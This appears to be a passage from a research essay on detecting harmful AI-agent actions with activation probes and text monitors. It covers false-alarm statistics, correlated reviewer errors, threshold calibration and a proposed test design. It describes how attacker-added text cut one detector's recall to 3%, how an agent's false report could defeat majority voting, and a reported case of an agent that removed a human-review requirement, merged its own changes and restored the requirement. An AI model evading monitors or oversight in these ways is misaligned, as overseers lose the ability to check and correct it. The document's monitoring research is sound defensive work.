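The 64% figure could be badly wrong even if the 2% error rate is right. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that an error rate per item only loosely limits the error rate per transcript. With 50 events per transcript and a 2% error rate, the share of transcripts with an error could be as low as 2%, if every event in those transcripts is wrong, or as high as 100%, if each transcript contains exactly one error.

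False alarms seem to cluster within runs. In Raghav's test, runs in which the AI agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If false alarms were independent, a 5% rate per call would have flagged about 69% of these runs, but the probe flagged 59%.

Suppose a role decoder confuses two similar participants in 4% of transcripts, swapping their roles in half the events there and in none elsewhere. It still swaps roles in 2% of events overall, but only 4% of transcripts contain a swap, so false alarms fall from 9.6% to 3.9% of harmless transcripts. However, the decoder does no better than chance in those 4%, which may be the transcripts where two users or two AI agents are easy to mix up. An attacker could also make errors coincide with an attack. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text that hijacked the AI agent, one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%.

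A decoder can reduce errors by reading the same event more than once, since a deletion may appear in the plan, the tool call and the final report. If it reads each event three times with independent 2% errors and takes the majority answer, it gets 0.12% of events wrong, and only about 6% of 50-event transcripts contain a swap. But if half of the errors affect all three readings, about 40% of transcripts still contain one.

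Kohli's study of language models as judges suggests how much correlation can cost. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine language models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Three readings with the same correlation would be worth 1.7.

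Majority voting could also hide deception. If the plan and the tool call show that the AI agent deleted a file, but its report and a later summary blame the user, the vote is tied, and one more false statement would create a majority blaming the user. A monitor should treat the conflict itself as evidence of possible deception.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer's effect is easiest to calculate with odds. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, multiply the odds that a case is genuine by each stage's recall divided by its false positive rate. In the assumed setting, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the first alarm multiplies them by 90, which gives the precision of 0.9%. An independent reviewer with the same recall and false positive rate multiplies them by 90 again, so 45% of the alarms that pass both stages are correct. Together, the two stages catch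 81% of harmful transcripts.

Most of this gain disappears if the stages share some of their mistakes. Suppose the reviewer automatically agrees with one in five of the first stage's false alarms and judges the rest independently. About 2,080 false alarms then remain instead of 100, and precision falls from 45% to under 4%. Noumi and colleagues call two prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency". Using a different model as the reviewer may not be enough, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer.

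Raghav combined the probe with a text monitor that read the same input. With false alarms allowed on about one in 20 harmless runs, the best combination caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while the probe alone caught 10. Raghav recommends a reviewer with different information, such as a person or a check on the drafted output before it takes effect.

Reading the text may be enough to catch role errors. If the decoder swaps the user and the model in "the user deleted the model's draft", a reviewer who reads the sentence can see the mistake. But a reviewer who reads only the text would probably also dismiss a correct alarm about a plan that the AI agent never wrote down.

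A probe that monitors for rare harm should pass its highest-scoring transcripts to a larger classifier. The system in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) instead passes on the cases closest to the probe's median score. That suits a test with many positive cases, but if one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, almost all the transcripts near the median are ordinary.

### What a claim about an alarm must specify

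A claim about an alarm must specify more than "the decoder has a 1% false positive rate." *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* lists eight things it must specify, including the unit scored, the threshold, the timing, and the cases used for calibration.

**The unit** for counting false alarms could be an event, a step, a transcript or a user's whole task. If errors are independent, a 1% false alarm rate per step means 39% of harmless 50-step transcripts raise an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a harmless sequence as a false alarm if any step crosses the threshold. The whole sequence is the right unit for an operator who stops the AI agent at the first alarm. If each alarm only sends one step to a reviewer, the rate per step gives the reviewer's workload.

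In Raghav's test, the per-call threshold caught 82% of leaking calls. But a threshold that stopped about one in 20 harmless runs caught only 26% of leaking runs by the first leak.

The alarm's threshold has to come from harmless transcripts that were not used in training or testing. If it is set at the highest score among m such transcripts, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence, this requires at least 59 transcripts at α = 5%, 299 at 1%, and about 33,000 at 0.009%. Meeting these minimums does not guarantee any level of recall. The transcripts must also be independent, so a thousand written from 20 templates may count as little more than 20.

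**The time horizon** specifies when the monitor reads and what it predicts. Predicting that the next tool call will delete the backup is different from predicting that the run will delete it at some point, and Raghav's probe was accurate only for the first kind of prediction. Any text monitor used for comparison should read the transcript up to the same moment.

Calibration may not carry over to a new setting. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, thresholds intended to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20%. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from a detector, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. Detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than guessing on another, where a language model prompted to check whether each action served the user's request reached an AUROC of 0.93. New participants and new wordings could shift a role decoder's scores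 in the same way.

### Decoding a transcript by hand

Suppose Priya, a system administrator, asks an AI agent to make room on a server. The transcript and the command that clears the temporary folder are invented:

| Step | Text | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Priya's request | "Free up space on the archive server, but keep last month's exports for Marco's team." | The AI agent should free up space and keep the exports; Marco's team is the beneficiary |
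| 2. A ticket the AI agent opens | "Delete the backups." | An instruction with no stated agent |
| 3. A comment on the ticket | "Dana wanted us to wipe the exports too, but Marco refused." | Dana proposed that a group wipe the exports; Marco refused |
| 4. The AI agent's reasoning | "They're duplicates, so they can go. I'll park the exports first." | The AI agent plans to delete the backups and move the exports |
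| 5. Tool call | `mv /archive/exports-2026-11 /tmp/hold` | The AI agent moves the exports to a temporary folder |
| 6. Tool call | `rm -r /archive/backups` | The AI agent deletes the backups |
| 7. Tool call | `clear-temp --all` | The AI agent deletes everything in the temporary folder, including the exports |

"Delete the backups" doesn't specify who should delete them. Grammatically, the agent is whoever the ticket addresses, perhaps a human colleague, and the AI agent fills that role only once it decides to act. A decoder that always picks an agent from the participants in the text might choose Priya. Training data for such cases is scarce. According to *Explicating the Implicit* (2024), most research on labelling roles has covered only phrases grammatically linked to the verb, and only a few small datasets cover whole documents.

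In step 4, "they" refers to the backups. A decoder that links it to the exports instead would raise an alarm that the AI agent plans to delete the exports. The AI agent does destroy the exports three steps later, but the alarm would be based on a misreading, and the same misreading would raise the same alarm in a transcript that ended harmlessly.

The exports also have three names: "last month's exports", "the exports" and a file path. The path spans several tokens, and the last may be just "11". A bilinear decoder given the activation at that token might not match it to the exports that Priya asked the AI agent to keep.

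Tool calls express roles through argument order. The first path after `mv` is what moves and the second is where it goes, so swapping them reverses the move.

A decoder also has to work out who belongs to a group, such as whether "us" in step 3 includes the AI agent. Marco's team needs the exports, but he acts alone when he refuses, so a decoder that treats "Marco" and "Marco's team" as one participant would misread one of the two sentences. Step 3 also contains the words "wipe the exports", but that was Dana's plan, and Marco turned it down.

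Moving files, deleting duplicates and clearing a temporary folder are each routine, and the harm appears only when the steps are combined. To detect it at step 7, a monitor must combine Priya's instruction in step 1, the new location in step 5 and the effect of the last command, which mentions neither the exports nor Marco's team. If the monitor reads each of these correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right about 94% of the time. A ledger of file locations would help, but a decoder that looks for "the AI agent deletes the exports" in any single step would find nothing in the text to decode.

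A real session in *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* has the same structure. An AI agent removed a repository's requirement for human review, merged its own changes, and put the requirement back. Each act can be legitimate with permission, so the study first checks whether the user authorised it.

Almost none of these obstacles involves swapping the agent and patient. The assumed 2% error rate leaves out missing agents, wrong referents and misread plans, which would add to the errors.

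### A test that would settle the matter

The test needs transcripts in which only the roles distinguish harm from routine work. Some pairs of commands naturally differ this way. For example, `cp live.db backup.db` and `cp backup.db live.db` contain the same words, but the first makes a backup and the second overwrites the live database with an old copy.

Pairs that involve people could use a privacy rule. In half of the transcripts, Anna may see Ben's records but Ben may not see Anna's, and the other half reverse the rule. Under each rule, the AI agent sometimes sends Anna's records to Ben and sometimes sends Ben's to Anna. Every name then appears equally often in every role, neither direction is always harmful, and a classifier that only counts words should score 50%.

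The AI agent should make its own choices in these runs, with requests and pressure that lead it to comply in some and refuse in others. The monitors would read each transcript up to the tool call, and the call itself would supply the label, so the label wouldn't depend on the agent's own account of what it was about to do. Only some runs should include written reasoning, to show whether activations help when the text doesn't reveal the choice.

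Researchers should withhold some participants, wordings and tools from training, first separately and then all together. The harmless transcripts should include permitted transfers, refusals, quoted instructions, hypothetical plans and records sent back to their owner. Researchers should report a separate false positive rate for each kind, because an average depends on how many transcripts of each kind are included.

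Five monitors would compete on the same transcripts:

| Monitor | What it receives | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | The words, without their order | The pairs are flawed |
| Linear probe | One activation | The model marks the role or the violation in the same way for new participants |
| Bilinear decoder | The activation and a participant's vector | Roles are readable for any participant supplied |
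| Language model trained on the same labels | The text up to the same moment | The text is enough, given labelled examples |
| Language model without this training | The same text | The text is enough even without labelled examples |

The text monitors must also get the AI agent's system prompt, which the monitors that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested did not receive. An activation is a fixed function of the text the model has read, so an ideal reader of the same text could do at least as well as a probe, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* proves. A probe can still be the better choice in practice because it needs less compute or fewer examples.

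The bilinear decoder should output who receives whose records, and ordinary code should compare that with the rule. This separates errors in reading roles from errors in judging permission. The linear probe can't compare two arbitrary participants if the activation stores only their role bindings. If the probe still detects violations under both versions of the rule, the model has probably computed whether the rule was broken itself.

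Each monitor should raise alarms on at most 1% of harmless transcripts. Its threshold should be set using at least 299 independent harmless transcripts and checked on others. With 400 independent harmful transcripts in each condition, the margin of error for recall would be at most about five percentage points. Supporting a false-alarm rate of 0.009% would take about 33,000 more harmless transcripts, which could come from ordinary traffic.

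The researchers should set the criteria for success before they see the results. To be worth including in a monitor, the bilinear decoder should catch more of the harmful transcripts than either text monitor at the same false positive rate, when the participants, wordings and tools are all new. If it only matches them, it could still be useful as a first stage because it takes less compute to run. If it separates the reversed pairs but also flags refusals, it can detect who would do what to whom, but not whether the AI agent is going to do it.
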